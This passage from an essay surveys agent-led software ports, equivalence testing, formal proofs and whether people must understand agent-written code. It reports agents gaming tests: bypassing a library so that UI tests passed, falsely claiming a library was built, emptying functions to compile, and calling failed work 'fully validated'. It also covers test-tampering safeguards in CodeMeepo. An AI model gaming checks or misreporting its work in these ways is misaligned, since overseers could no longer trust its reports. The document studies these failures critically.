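This raised the score to 0.723, closing less than a quarter of the gap to a reference solution's 0.980. But simply telling the best unassisted agent to continue lowered its score from 0.676 to 0.628 after one extra round of work and to about 0.60 after two, according to 机器之心's *整仓迁移交给Coding Agent，训练与推理行为还能对齐吗？* (2026), a report on the study by a Chinese technology site. Without specific evidence of a fault, an agent may break code that was already right.

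These scores also cast doubt on a claim by Cai and colleagues that translation between the two frameworks is nearly solved when the hardware stays the same. In their trial, GPT-5.5 translated 12 projects and passed 116 of 117 checks. Feng and colleagues' agents did much worse, possibly because they had only three hours per task and had to reproduce complicated training and serving code. It is safer to conclude that agents translate some machine-learning projects very reliably and others poorly.

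Agents seem to check their own work unevenly. Cai and colleagues found that Opus 5 usually ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that one such run would take a few hours and submitted its code without attempting the run. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ran another experiment, got a score far below the published one and still called its work "fully validated".

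Bun's port also had a much larger budget. Dozens of agents worked on it at once, using $165,000 of model time, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Opus 5's best setting in SWE Refactor Bench cost about $75 per task. If cmark, with 22,619 lines, cost the average amount, that was a third of a cent per line. The benchmark's agents had 30 hours for cmark, which is more time per line than Bun's 11 days allowed.

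Size alone can make an unaided migration much harder. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ben-Israel and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' pass rates fell from 91.3% on projects with under 10,000 lines to 15.3% on those with more than 50,000. Bun had over 500,000 lines, but its agents translated it file by file from a shared guide, so none of them had to work with the whole program at once.

Sumner also used a different model, mostly Claude Fable 5, which wasn't among the eight in SWE Refactor Bench. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have come out since the benchmark was published in August. XStack appeared in November but tested the same generation of models, and Opus 5 again came first. Current agents would probably do better on both benchmarks.

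Finally, companies tend to write about ports that worked, while Hong and colleagues reported all 520 attempts, including the hundreds that failed. If companies have abandoned many agent-led ports without announcing it, the public record of production ports overstates how often they succeed.

### Decisions that people had already made

Hong and colleagues, not the agents, chose the goals in SWE Refactor Bench. They began with migrations that a maintainer would consider overdue, then looked for suitable projects. An agent assigned to rewrite cmark in Rust couldn't conclude that the rewrite wasn't worth doing. People also set the goals in other benchmarks. Professional engineers write the problem statements for the refactoring tasks published by Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI.

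People had also chosen projects that suited this kind of testing. Each could run in a container and had an interface that outside users relied on, such as a set of web addresses or functions that other programs could call. The projects were public too, so the models may have seen their code and documentation in training. A company's private billing system might have none of these advantages.

Even the rule that behaviour must stay the same needed human interpretation. For cmark, Hong and colleagues gave the verifiers 15 areas where a difference would count and 11 where it wouldn't. Those 11 included the layout of the program's internal data and behaviour that the original got wrong. Somebody had to decide that users had no right to rely on these. This was fairly easy for cmark, which has a single file listing the functions that other programs may use. The water company has no such list for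 its 1998 billing program. If the new version leaves out a blank line at the end of a file, a verifier agent can prove that the files differ, but somebody still has to find out whether the bank's computer needs it.

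## Equivalence tests and proofs in place of human reading

People read only part of the new code in Bun and the Copilot runtime, and nobody reviewed AICode's. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, so they need some other reason to trust the code. The verifier agents in SWE Refactor Bench provided such a reason by searching for differences between two programs. Other tools generate tests from the old code or prove mathematically that a program never does certain things.

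### Translating C one function at a time

In C, as in Zig, programmers must release memory by hand. Memory errors cause up to 70% of serious security holes, according to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) is a research programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Arvinte and Cornelius work on it at Intel, where they built a translation tool called IDEAS.

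The model inside IDEAS has much less freedom than Bun's agents had. It doesn't choose what to translate, edit files or run anything. Ordinary software does all that, and asks the model for one function or data structure at a time. If the town library's program were in C, the translation would go roughly like this:

1. The software works out which functions call which, and starts with those that call no others.
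2. It sends the model the function that counts chargeable days, along with any Rust code it needs and some examples of C code that calls it.
3. The Rust compiler checks the model's answer. Every file contains a line that forbids unsafe code, so an answer that uses any won't compile, and the software asks again.
4. The model writes a wrapper, which lets the remaining C code call the Rust function exactly as it called the old one.
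5. The software runs the library's tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, the model translates the function again from scratch. Otherwise the software moves on to the next function.

An evaluation team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried such tools on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, with tests written by experts. Without test results to guide them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 73 translations that passed all their tests, and GPT-5.4 produced 63. When the models had test results during the translation, they produced 75 and 70.

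Intel also tried translating a much larger program without using its tests. It was a command-line program of about 112,000 lines, built on libgit2, a C library that implements Git's core functions. Claude Opus 4.6 translated some 4,600 functions and other pieces at about 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 total. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code. Its `help` command worked, but `git blame`, which lists who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

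In one place, the new code compared the memory addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, so it always treated them as different. The model had also left several file-handling functions as empty stubs. Neither mistake can corrupt memory, so the Rust compiler did not reject them. A developer working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs. After that, the program's benchmark script ran without crashing, and the output of `git blame` on Git's own code exactly matched the original's. The repair was quick for a program of this size, but other commands may still contain faults.

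### Tests generated from the old code

Many C programs have no tests that would work on a Rust version, so Intel had an agent write some. The agent, running Claude Mythos Preview, worked on 68 C libraries from the same collection. For each library, it had to choose inputs to the public functions that would make the code take every branch, meaning both outcomes of every `if`. A coverage tool measured how many branches the tests reached. The wrappers give the Rust version the C version's interface, so the same tests can run on both, and the C version supplies the expected results.

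The tests covered 88% of branches on average, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. Arvinte and Cornelius found that, in the two libraries with the lowest coverage, no call to a public function could reach the uncovered branches. When they used these tests to guide translations, the results were as good as with the experts' tests.

The tests Intel's agent wrote are better evidence than the ones AICode's agent wrote for its own code, because Intel's agent saw only the C code and couldn't copy a translator's mistake into its tests. An expert also doesn't need to suggest every unusual case, because covering every branch means testing rules like the one for care homes.

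But a test suite can cover every branch and still miss a fault. Suppose the old program counts calendar days, while the new one counts hours, divides by 24 and drops the remainder. When the clocks go forward, a book that is ten days late is only 239 hours late, so the new program counts nine days. The old code has no branch for the clock change, so nothing prompts the agent to test it.

None of these libraries had more than 3,500 lines. Intel's researchers say dividing a program of millions of lines among test-writing agents is an open problem. The tests also avoid inputs for which the C language doesn't define a result, because the old program's output for those inputs may be accidental.

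### An oracle that agents may not change

CodeMeepo is a system for porting whole programs without human help, developed at Microsoft by Habibi, Wu and colleagues (*CodeMeepo*, 2026). It assigns the work to agents with eight roles. An analyst studies the old program, others divide the work into milestones and plan it, and a translator writes the code. A validator runs the tests, and a parity agent looks for anything the port has left out. A benchmarker measures the finished port's speed, and an optimiser tries to improve it.

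An ordinary program, not the agents, decides when the work is finished. The agents write reports to files, and the program reads them and applies fixed rules to choose what happens next. Each milestone has its own tests, and the port must also pass the tests from all earlier milestones. If the agents use up their attempts at a milestone, the program postpones the failing tests and tries them once more later.

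Someone other than the agents has to write the acceptance tests before the port begins, because agents that could rewrite the tests could pass by making them easier. The translator never sees the tests' code, only the validator's report on what failed. However, the ban on changing the tests is enforced mostly by instructions. The parity agent and the benchmarker have no tool for editing files, but the validator has one for writing its report, and only its instructions prevent it from editing the tests. For the published scores, the researchers ran a clean copy of the tests, so an agent couldn't have improved its score by tampering with them.

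They compared CodeMeepo with their own implementation of ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent design. Both used Claude Sonnet 5.

| Port | Tests | Passed by CodeMeepo | Passed by ReCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Java libraries to Python | 1,180 | 1,166 | 1,029 |
| Four C programs to Rust | 63 | 63 | 47 |
| xcvrd from Python to Rust | 105 | 105 | 53 |

The last program, xcvrd, is the hardest of the nine. Its 15,554 lines of Python manage the plug-in optical modules that connect cables to a network switch, and it constantly exchanges data with hardware and three databases. A single Copilot agent passed only 27 of the tests.

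CodeMeepo's agents could run the scoring tests throughout the port of xcvrd and keep fixing failures, which makes their perfect score less surprising. Nobody had to read the Rust, but someone had to know what a switch needs from xcvrd to write the tests. Habibi and colleagues wrote them for a simulated switch, on which the tests plug in and remove modules, cause hardware faults and restart the program. They also ran an early version of the tests on a fake program that wrote placeholder data, to make sure the fake program failed.

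After the planned milestones, the parity agent compared the two programs piece by piece. It found four things that the port lacked and no test covered, including the original's command-line options and a short wait for a newly inserted module to settle. The agents then added them. A comparison like this might have caught the missing approval emails in the shopping-centre program. Alves made an independent list of what that program does, but nobody did the same for xcvrd, so we can't tell how much the parity agent missed.

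Five rounds of optimisation improved five of the ten speed benchmarks by more than 5%, with an average improvement of 25% across those five. For example, the optimised port reported a hardware fault 1.9 times as fast and used 12.2% less processor time when idle. These figures compare it with the port before optimisation, not with the Python original. They come from one run of each version, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

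### Building to the test

Tests that agents can't change may still lead them to build the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to recreate a table from Microsoft's Fluent UI. The original table, which lets users sort rows, select them and resize columns, uses React, and the new version had to use Angular, another framework for building web pages. The agents had to deliver a library of parts that other programmers could reuse in their own pages.

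The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. The tests work by clicking and typing on a page, so they ran on a small demo page that was supposed to use the library. For each of four features (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation), the researchers then checked whether the demo page called the library's code or contained its own.

GitHub Copilot's command-line agent attempted the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5:

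| Agent's access to the tests | Claude's scores | GPT's scores | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, "not as the goal" | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, with looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Agents that couldn't run the tests built real libraries, but those libraries failed 33 to 74 of the tests. Nearly every agent that could run the tests got an almost perfect score. In seven of those 12 runs, however, the demo page did some of the library's work, and the library's own code for that feature was missing or unused. One agent put everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet reported that it had implemented one. The GPT agent that scored 161 never ran the tests, and it built a real library.

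Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing some of the library code with code that did nothing, a check much like planting defects. When they disabled resizing in one GPT library, the demo still passed all 29 resizing tests. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use caused 12 of the 29 tests to fail.

The tests were sound, since a correct library would have passed them all, but they checked behaviour without checking that it came from the library. A programmer who opened the finished code would soon have noticed that the library was missing. CodeMeepo's parity agent might have noticed too, but it could have accepted an unused library.

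The experiment covered only one task, two models and 18 runs, so it can't show how common this is. The looser instructions also differed in several ways, so we don't know how much the words "not as the goal" helped. But similar things have happened elsewhere. Some of Bun's agents emptied out functions so that the code would compile. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two models repair six difficult security holes, and found that the models often added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers recommend oversight by engineers who know the codebase.

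### From tests to proofs

There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so Bun's 100 billion fuzzing runs could cover only a tiny fraction of what its parsers might receive. A proof can cover them all. Suppose the library's program calculates a fee in cents from the number of chargeable days, *d*:

- fee = the smaller of 25*d* and 1,000

A proof that no fee exceeds $10 needs only two cases. If 25*d* is at most 1,000 cents, the fee is 25*d*, so it is within the limit. If 25*d* is more than 1,000 cents, the fee is exactly 1,000 cents. Every number of days falls into one of these cases, so nobody has to test each number separately.

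Real programs need far longer proofs, which people write in a formal language so that a program called a proof checker can verify every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects any mistake and the agent can try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported the largest demonstration of this approach so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Its fuzz tests are small programs that take any sequence of bytes and pass it to some of a library's functions. Claude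 had to prove that no input would crash these programs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions. Claude proved that each of 239 such programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, provided that

- the input is smaller than 64 MB;
- the program runs as a single thread, with all its code in one file compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor;
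- the program has a fixed amount of memory;
- Linux and the processor behave as the mathematical model of them says.

The work took a few weeks. Claude fixed some of the libraries' bugs along the way, so some proofs apply only to the repaired versions, and it failed to prove the property for some of the programs it tried. The Rocq proof checker verified the finished proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts their length at a billion lines. Nobody needs to read the proofs if the checker works, the model is accurate and the property is the right one.

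The proofs don't cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call, or faults that need two threads, like the old bug in Bun's compression streams. They also apply to RISC-V processors, whereas most PCs and servers use x86. A week later, the security company Zellic published a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, and that experts guided the AI models working on the proof. A proof about compiled code has the advantage that it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

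### Safe, equivalent or right

A program can be free of memory errors and still charge the wrong fee. Suppose the town cuts its late fee from 25 cents a day to 10, and three programmers each write a new version of the library's program. For the book returned ten days late, with two uncharged Sundays in between, the old program charged $2.00 and the new versions should charge $0.80.

| New version | Fee | No memory errors | Equivalent to the old program | What the town wants |
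|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old rate but forgets Sundays | $2.50 | Yes | No | No |
| Copies the old program exactly | $2.00 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses the new rate and skips Sundays | $0.80 | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic and Theorem proved something like what the third column describes. All three versions could pass such a proof because it doesn't cover fees. An equivalence proof would show that the old and new programs charge the same fee for every combination of dates and account number. It would rule out the first version, but also the third version, which the town needs.

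The three properties also require different people to write them. Freedom from memory errors means the same thing in every program, so someone can specify it without knowing anything about libraries or fines. In the Anthropic project, the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which functions to call and which assertions to include, and the researchers translated the expected outcomes into formal statements.

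Equivalence tests and proofs treat the old program's output as correct, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same output, such as whether the unpaid fees may appear in a different order. Intel's agent and CodeMeepo's researchers tested equivalence on selected inputs, which is much weaker than a proof. Habibi and colleagues note that no method can check full equivalence for all programs, although a proof may be possible for a particular pair. Nobody has published such a proof for Bun or the Copilot runtime. A proof for an inherited program in an old language would also require a precise mathematical description of how that language works.

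Someone who knows the system has to state what users need. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, a shared record of payments that many computers maintain together. The network accepts a transaction before processing it, and the sender might spend the money set aside for the processing fee in between. Category Labs therefore proved that any accepted transaction can still pay its fee when the network processes it. General checks for memory errors would not have tested this property. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when people had to write it themselves, and the company thinks agents could now do more than 95% of the work. Someone would still have to choose this property to prove. The proof was also about a model of the design, so it doesn't by itself show that the code follows the design.

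Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise. In their example, the head of Claude Code used a few short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 describe a piece of Anthropic's software in formal terms, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the software is correct.

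Agents can suggest some of the properties themselves. In an earlier project, Anthropic had an agent read popular Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas, and infer rules their code should obey. One such rule might be that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent then looked for inputs that broke the rules and found real bugs, though people checked the findings extensively before reporting them to the developers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find faults that break a program's unwritten rules and seldom cause a crash. The simplest worked best.

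An agent reading the library's code could probably infer that no fee should exceed $10, and a librarian who can't program could confirm it. But the librarian would be confirming the rule in English, and the agent could still make a mistake when translating it into the formula to be proved. Suppose the new program stores fees in dollars, but the agent assumes cents and writes "fee ≤ 1000". If the program mistakenly capped fees at $100, it could charge $12.50, and the proof checker would still accept a proof that it satisfies the formula. The mistake is easy to find by first testing the formula on a fee it should reject.

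## Whether people must understand the code afterwards

Suppose the town library's new loans program gives the same fees as the old one for a million past returns, and a proof checker has confirmed that no fee exceeds $10. Agents wrote the code, and nobody at the library has read it. A year later the council decides that schools should pay no late fees, so somebody has to change the program. Long before coding agents existed, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the code and its documentation aren't enough to make such a change.

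### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) claimed that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain while writing a program, rather than the program text. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

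In one of Naur's examples, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler to a slightly larger language. The group that wrote the compiler gave them the annotated code, a written discussion of the design, and advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The original programmers saw the problem immediately and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

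Naur thought a programmer with the theory knows how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand. A programmer can usually make a change in several ways that all give the right output. At the library, the quickest way to exempt schools is to give them account numbers starting with 9, since the program already charges those accounts nothing, and every test passes. But those numbers belong to care homes. If the town ends its agreement with the care homes and somebody deletes the rule, schools will start getting bills.

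Naur considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. New programmers can learn the theory by working alongside the old ones, but he thought recovering it from documents alone was "strictly impossible". If the old team has gone, he advised the new one to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old program.

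Naur's recommendation to start again is nearly the opposite of Spolsky's advice 15 years later. His reason was that the new team would build its own theory, or understanding, of the new program while writing it. If agents write it instead, the team gets a new program without that understanding.

### Agents that can reread everything

Naur's argument for "strictly impossible" is that, to fit a new demand into a program, a programmer has to see which existing part it resembles, and nobody can state the criteria for this any more than for recognising a face or a tune. That was a good argument against replacing programmers with written rules, but it is weaker against language models, because neural networks learned to recognise faces and tunes from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. A model might learn to recognise similarities between programs in the same way.

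Naur's examples are harder to dismiss. The second compiler group misused the design even though it was motivated and had all the documents. Naur also described a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them.

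A coding agent starts with no such memory, but it can search 200,000 lines whenever it needs to, and for some jobs that works just as well. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) tested six agents on artificial programs. In one type of task, the agent had to add an input to a function and pass it through as many as 200 others. The agents were nearly perfect at most of these tasks regardless of size, often because they wrote a short script to make the changes.

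The agents did much worse when Balepur and colleagues gave them two overlapping sections of code and asked them to move the shared logic into one place while keeping every difference. The task needed little editing, but accuracy fell sharply as the code got longer. The agents relied too much on names in the code and had trouble isolating single-line differences. Balepur and colleagues also looked at agents fixing bugs in real projects. The number of times an agent read or analysed code predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines it changed, though both correlations were weak (−0.20 and −0.16).

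The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may manage longer programs. The artificial programs also did random calculations that served no purpose, so the experiment tested whether agents understand what code does, which is only part of what Naur meant by a theory.

### What the code leaves out

An agent can't find a reason that nobody wrote down, however well it reads. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) builds on Naur and distinguishes three problems that make software hard to change. Technical debt is messy code, cognitive debt is a loss of shared understanding among the people who work on the system, and intent debt is the absence of any record of goals, constraints and reasons.

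Storey taught a course in which student teams built software quickly with AI. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. An agent could probably have worked out how the parts actually interacted, but it would have had to guess why the students had designed them that way.

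Rejected options are especially easy to lose, because a program contains only what its makers chose. Imagine that the library once sent its file of unpaid fees every hour instead of every night, but went back to a nightly file after the accounts office billed some members twice. Years later, an agent reads the code, finds no record of the problem, and suggests an hourly file to keep the accounts more up to date.

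A team can record such things as they happen. Storey recommends decision records, short notes of what the team decided, why, and what it decided against. She warns that the reasons may be impossible to recover later. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) is more optimistic than Naur about writing. It draws on literate programming, in which programmers explain code in prose as they write it. Supporters of this practice believe that good prose can convey a program's theory very well. Naur's compiler shows that thorough documentation can fail, but not that it always will, and a model may make better use of long documents than a busy programmer does.

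Rewrites by agents may leave better records than rewrites by people, since few human programmers leave anything like Sumner's porting guide or Abenhaïm's session logs. But the logs cover only the options that came up in the sessions, so they won't include the accounts office if nobody mentioned it.

### Code that nobody has read

In *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, the programmer Jiacai Liu argues that code people don't understand shouldn't run in production, because when it fails they won't know where to start looking. Liu objects that the team merged Bun's port as a single pull request of 6,755 commits, six days after opening it. Two bots had approved it, and the only human reviewer listed had yet to respond. Liu adds that however good the tests are, a codebase that nobody on the team has fully read "remains a black box to its maintainers".

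According to Liu, agents translate each function so that it behaves like the original, but may miss invariants that span many functions and that only the code's author knows. Liu therefore expects the port to work at first, then crash inexplicably perhaps six months later under some unusual load.

Most of the 19 early regressions could each be found by looking at a single function, and the team fixed them all, so it evidently knew where to look. However, faults that involve several functions and unusual timing take longer to appear, so a list of the bugs found so far can't rule them out.

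Liu's standard is also stricter than most human teams could meet. Storey points out that software has always depended on enough shared understanding across a team, rather than on one person understanding the whole system. A fairer version of Liu's rule would require somebody to understand each part.

A faithful port can come close to this if the original team is still there. Liu quotes Sumner as saying that the architecture and data structures would not change. The Rust also reads much like the Zig, so a programmer who knew where the old code handled hot reloading can find the corresponding code in the new version. In Naur's terms, the program stayed alive because the people with its theory stayed. But the resemblance will fade as the team rewrites the Rust in a more natural style, and it helps newcomers who never knew the Zig very little. A port also can't make an inherited system familiar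 if nobody knew the old version.

Oren Eini, who reviews code for a project with over a million lines, asks for less than Liu does. In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, he writes that somebody needs a real understanding of how data moves through the system and how its parts relate, though nobody needs to know every line. Without that understanding, a reviewer is only rubber-stamping. By this standard, Sumner probably understands the new Bun, but Abenhaïm probably doesn't understand the part of AICode that reopens a panel, since he couldn't say whether his agent had chosen the right order for doing so.

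Eini also thinks people can't keep such a picture up to date if agents produce 30,000 lines a day. Bun's port added about 92,000 a day, but most of those lines followed a design that Sumner already knew. A redesign at that rate would be much harder to keep up with.

Eini rejects the idea that more agents can solve this by testing and reviewing the first agent's work, calling it "genuinely insane for anything that matters". He says production failures at Amazon and Microsoft have already shown this, but gives no sources or details, so we can't tell whether human reviewers would have prevented them. Bun's reviewing agents did catch serious memory bugs, so agents can find some of each other's mistakes. Eini's objection is more convincing as a warning against relying on agent reviewers alone.

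### Leaving maintenance to agents

If agents can both write and repair the code, perhaps it doesn't matter that people find it hard to follow. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found developers already working this way. They accepted working code before they understood it, then handed bugs back to an agent and relied on regression tests to check the repair. One said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it".

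The evidence for this approach is mixed. In experiments by Patel and colleagues, agents fixed bugs in agent-written code almost as often as in human-written code. But agents in SlopCodeBench usually made their own programs more tangled, much as later programmers did with Naur's compiler.

A team that can't read its code also can't take over when the agent gets stuck. Six of the 33 people interviewed for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) described repeatedly pasting error messages into a model without getting working code or a better understanding of the problem. Newer agents probably get stuck less often, but when one does, someone who has to learn the system from scratch will take much longer to help than someone who already knows it.

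An agent may also lose earlier corrections by replacing code instead of repairing it. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, also by Eini, gives a hypothetical example in which someone spends a week correcting an agent's work until a feature behaves exactly as it should. Six months later, another agent rewrites the feature from scratch and loses all of those corrections. Written instructions can preserve some corrections, as Abenhaïm's do, if someone keeps the instructions up to date.

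### How much people understand of code they didn't write

Oertel and colleagues also measured how much understanding people lose when a model writes their code. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve two short Java problems, one by hand and one with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without solving it. They then planted faults in each person's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third problem, and asked the participants to find the faults.

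| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code best when they had written it themselves, but they understood code they had prompted for much better than code they had never seen. Participants took about 25 minutes to write a solution by hand and 15 with the chatbot, and spent only half a minute longer looking for faults when they had used the chatbot. They didn't use the time they saved to test more thoroughly. Ten, including one who remarked, "That's a problem for my future self," said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

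The comparison with unseen code is approximate, because that code had five faults and the other code had four. Each solution was also a single function, and participants looked for the faults soon after writing it. In an agent-led rewrite, by contrast, the person in charge may never have looked at most of the new code, so the last row of the table is probably the closest match for those parts, unless the rewrite ports a program they know.

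Oertel and colleagues summarise several other small experiments, which don't all agree:

- Balepur and others had 54 students build a website. Those who used a coding agent scored much lower than those who used a chatbot on questions about what was in their code and what it was for.
- Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI help did worse on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had left the coding to the AI.
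- Qiao and others had 15 people work on an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot helped them complete the tasks but didn't improve their understanding of the code, though people who checked its work often understood more.
- Alakmeh and others found no major difference in a study of 21 people.

Delegating more of the coding seems to reduce people's understanding of the code, while checking the result seems to improve it. But an experiment on a few hours' work can't show what a team will know about a rewritten system two years later. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' experiences, describes research in this area as growing rapidly but still fragmented.

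### Making a system work and answering for it

Suppose a library's software bills a member $12.50, although no fee should exceed $10. An agent could probably find the fault, fix it and test the fix in minutes, and nobody at the library would have to understand the code.

The library's director still has to answer for the mistake. She has to decide whether to refund everyone who overpaid and whether to keep the program running in the meantime, then explain to the council how the mistake happened. An agent can count the incorrect bills and draft the explanation, but the council can't hold an agent responsible, and the library's members need someone with the authority to refund them.

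The director doesn't need to know any Rust for this, but she does need to know that the town set the cap, what checks the library ran before it introduced the program, and whether she can believe the explanation of the fault. Directors, ministers and chief executives have always answered for systems they couldn't have built. Before agents, she would have asked the programmer, who could explain the code and whose work another programmer could check. If the only explanation now comes from the agent that wrote the code, she has much less evidence for judging whether it is true.

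A plausible explanation may also make people too confident. Storey cites Shaw and Nave, who found that people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the output was wrong. For the same reason, she warns against having AI generate all the documentation, which may make a team appear to understand the system when it doesn't.

The library could tell the two apart by asking the person responsible to predict the fees for ten unusual loans, or the effect of a planned change, before running the program. Someone who keeps getting the answers wrong doesn't understand the program well enough to vouch for it. This test draws on Storey, who treats it as a warning sign when a developer's change produces a result the developer didn't expect.

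How much people must understand the code depends on what a failure would do. A scrambled sentence in AICode's panel annoys the user, but if the water company's billing program overcharges thousands of people, somebody may have to defend it to a regulator. Participants in a 22-person focus group described by Oertel and colleagues saw the real risk to an organisation as accepting responsibility for parts of a system that it doesn't fully understand. Eini's case against leaving AI to supervise AI is strongest for critical systems. Even if the supervising agents were very reliable, a person who approved such a system based only on their checks couldn't say much in its defence if it failed.

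Some of the developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* want people to review the intention behind a change, using summaries of what the new code means. This would suit the director better than reading 800,000 lines of Rust. The summaries would have to be accurate, so someone should check at least a sample of them against the code or the program's behaviour.

### Whether better models will remove the need

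Models are improving quickly, so a weakness found in GPT-5.5 is a poor reason to train a team of experts for the next ten years. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published the results of 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, but other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

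Readers can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. But the direction fits what has happened with rewrites. A port is a fairly well-specified task once someone has decided that the new program must match the old one, so we should expect agents to port larger programs with fewer mistakes and less supervision. They will probably get better at diagnosing faults too.

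Choosing the goal, such as deciding what the library should change, is a different sort of task from making the Rust version pass a set of tests, because a computer can't check the answer. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to more complex work. The newsletter Understanding AI observes that people at work sometimes have to figure out what needs doing first.

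Later that month, METR tested models on some tasks of this kind in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is a bit like choosing the goal of a rewrite, since both require judging what is worth finding out or changing. This evidence only covers models in late 2026, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit.

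Nobody knows how fast this kind of judgement will improve, and forecasts depend heavily on the rate. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models when AI will surpass top human experts. Its forecast is February 2029 if AI's sense of which measurements reflect real value improves slowly, and June 2027 if it improves as fast as judgement that experiments can readily test. The slower rate is an assumption, so we can't use the model to determine which rate is right.

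Even an agent with excellent judgement would have to see the care homes' agreement or ask the people who signed it. A more capable agent may be better at noticing when to ask, and could interview the accounts office as well as any consultant could. It could then provide much of what an expert now supplies from memory, as long as somebody still remembers it or has kept the documents.

People may also disagree about the library's goal. Suppose the branch librarians want to abolish late fees because the fees keep poorer families away, while the town treasurer wants to keep the income. A model could estimate how many members would come back and how much money the town would lose. Those estimates might change some minds, but they wouldn't settle how much income the town should give up to bring those families back. The council could let an agent decide that too, but the council would still have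 to explain the decision to residents.
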